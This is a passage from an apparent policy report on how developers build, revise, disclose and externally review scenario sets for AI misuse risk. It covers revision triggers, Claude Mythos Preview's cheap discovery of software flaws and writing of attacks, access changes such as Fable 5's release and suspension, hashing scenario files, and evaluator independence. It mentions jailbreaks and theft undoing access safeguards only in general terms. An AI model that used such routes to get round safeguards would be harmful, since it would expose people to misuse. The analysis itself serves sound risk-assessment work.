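| A new capability result | Reasons for excluding weak actors | Empty cells in the grid |
| An incident outside the set | The dimensions or the groups | A place for the incident, then a search for similar ones |
| An indicator at its ceiling | Estimates of uplift | The link between test scores and harm, using a harder test |
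| A change in access or safeguards | The share of attackers who can use the model | Scenarios that depend on the changed safeguard |

Claude Mythos Preview shows how the first and last of these events can interact. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for some of them, with the cheapest runs costing less than $50. SaferAI's amateur has a budget of up to $1,000, enough for about 20 such runs. An analyst who had excluded amateurs from such attacks because finding a flaw takes an expert months would need a different reason to keep excluding them.

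The model's restricted access could be that reason, but access can change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. The statement "amateurs cannot use this model" could have been true, then false, then true again within a month. If an exclusion depends on a limit on access, the recorded reason should name that limit, so that anyone who hears of a release, theft or working jailbreak knows which scenarios to reopen.

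Access also includes the tools connected to a model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that misuse is especially hard to anticipate when a model's abilities depend on prompts and connected tools. Giving an existing model control of a web browser may therefore justify revising the scenario set, even if the model has not changed.

A team should write down in advance what will trigger a revision of the scenario set, because after an incident, the people deciding whether to revise it may be those whose product launch a revision would delay. The safety case sketched in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) allows a buffer for expected improvements, including a year of better prompts and supporting software. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. A scenario set could have a similar limit, such as "valid until any available model completes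 eight-hour cyber tasks".

Triggers can also be too sensitive. If every new benchmark score led to a full revision, the team would never finish a revision, and people would begin to ignore the triggers. To avoid this, the team first does a short check of which exclusions, groups or estimates depend on what has changed, then reopens only those. If it has coded its scenarios, it can find the affected items in minutes.

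### Secrecy and outside review

All these checks require someone outside the team to see the scenarios. Publishing them would let the most people check, but attackers could learn from detailed scenarios which targets are weak, which steps are hardest and which safeguards the developer relies on. If everything stays secret, nobody outside can find an empty column or question an exclusion.

Some scenarios would teach an attacker more than others. A ransomware gang would learn little from SaferAI's fifth scenario, which describes what gangs already do. A detailed account of how a biological attack could succeed might teach its readers a great deal, so a developer should publish no more than the general category. The most sensitive parts of a scenario are usually the attack steps and the weaknesses they exploit, while the faults reviewers most need to find are often in the structure of the set.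 A company can therefore publish its grid, the number of scenarios in each cell, its general reasons for leaving cells empty and a broad range of harm for each group, without describing how any attack works.

A company can also prove that it did not rewrite its scenarios after an incident. It uses a standard program to compute a hash of the scenario file, which is a short code that would change if the file changed, and publishes only the hash. If an incident happens later, the company can show the original file to an assessor, who checks that it still matches the hash. This allows a fair back-test without revealing the scenarios to anyone else.

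Outside assessors with confidential access can examine the details. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party may review it, and then it goes to the decision-makers. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. For a scenario set, the developer would have to explain why its scenarios are enough, rather than wait for the reviewer to find a missing one.

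Such reviews can also create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues report criticism that safety cases are very hard to write and review well, and they find little empirical evidence that the cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Assessors also may not be independent, because the company often chooses and pays them. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their outside evaluators' financial ties, role in company governance and commercial dependence on the company.

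In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a scenario set through several revisions and see much more than visitors who test a finished model for a few weeks.

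Outside evaluators can check the scenarios only if their terms let them see the full set and the record of exclusions, speak to the people who made the estimates, and report their conclusions without the company's approval. None of the twelve frameworks in place at the end of 2025 included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. An evaluator whose job covers only model tests might not learn which scenarios the company left out, even after a year there.
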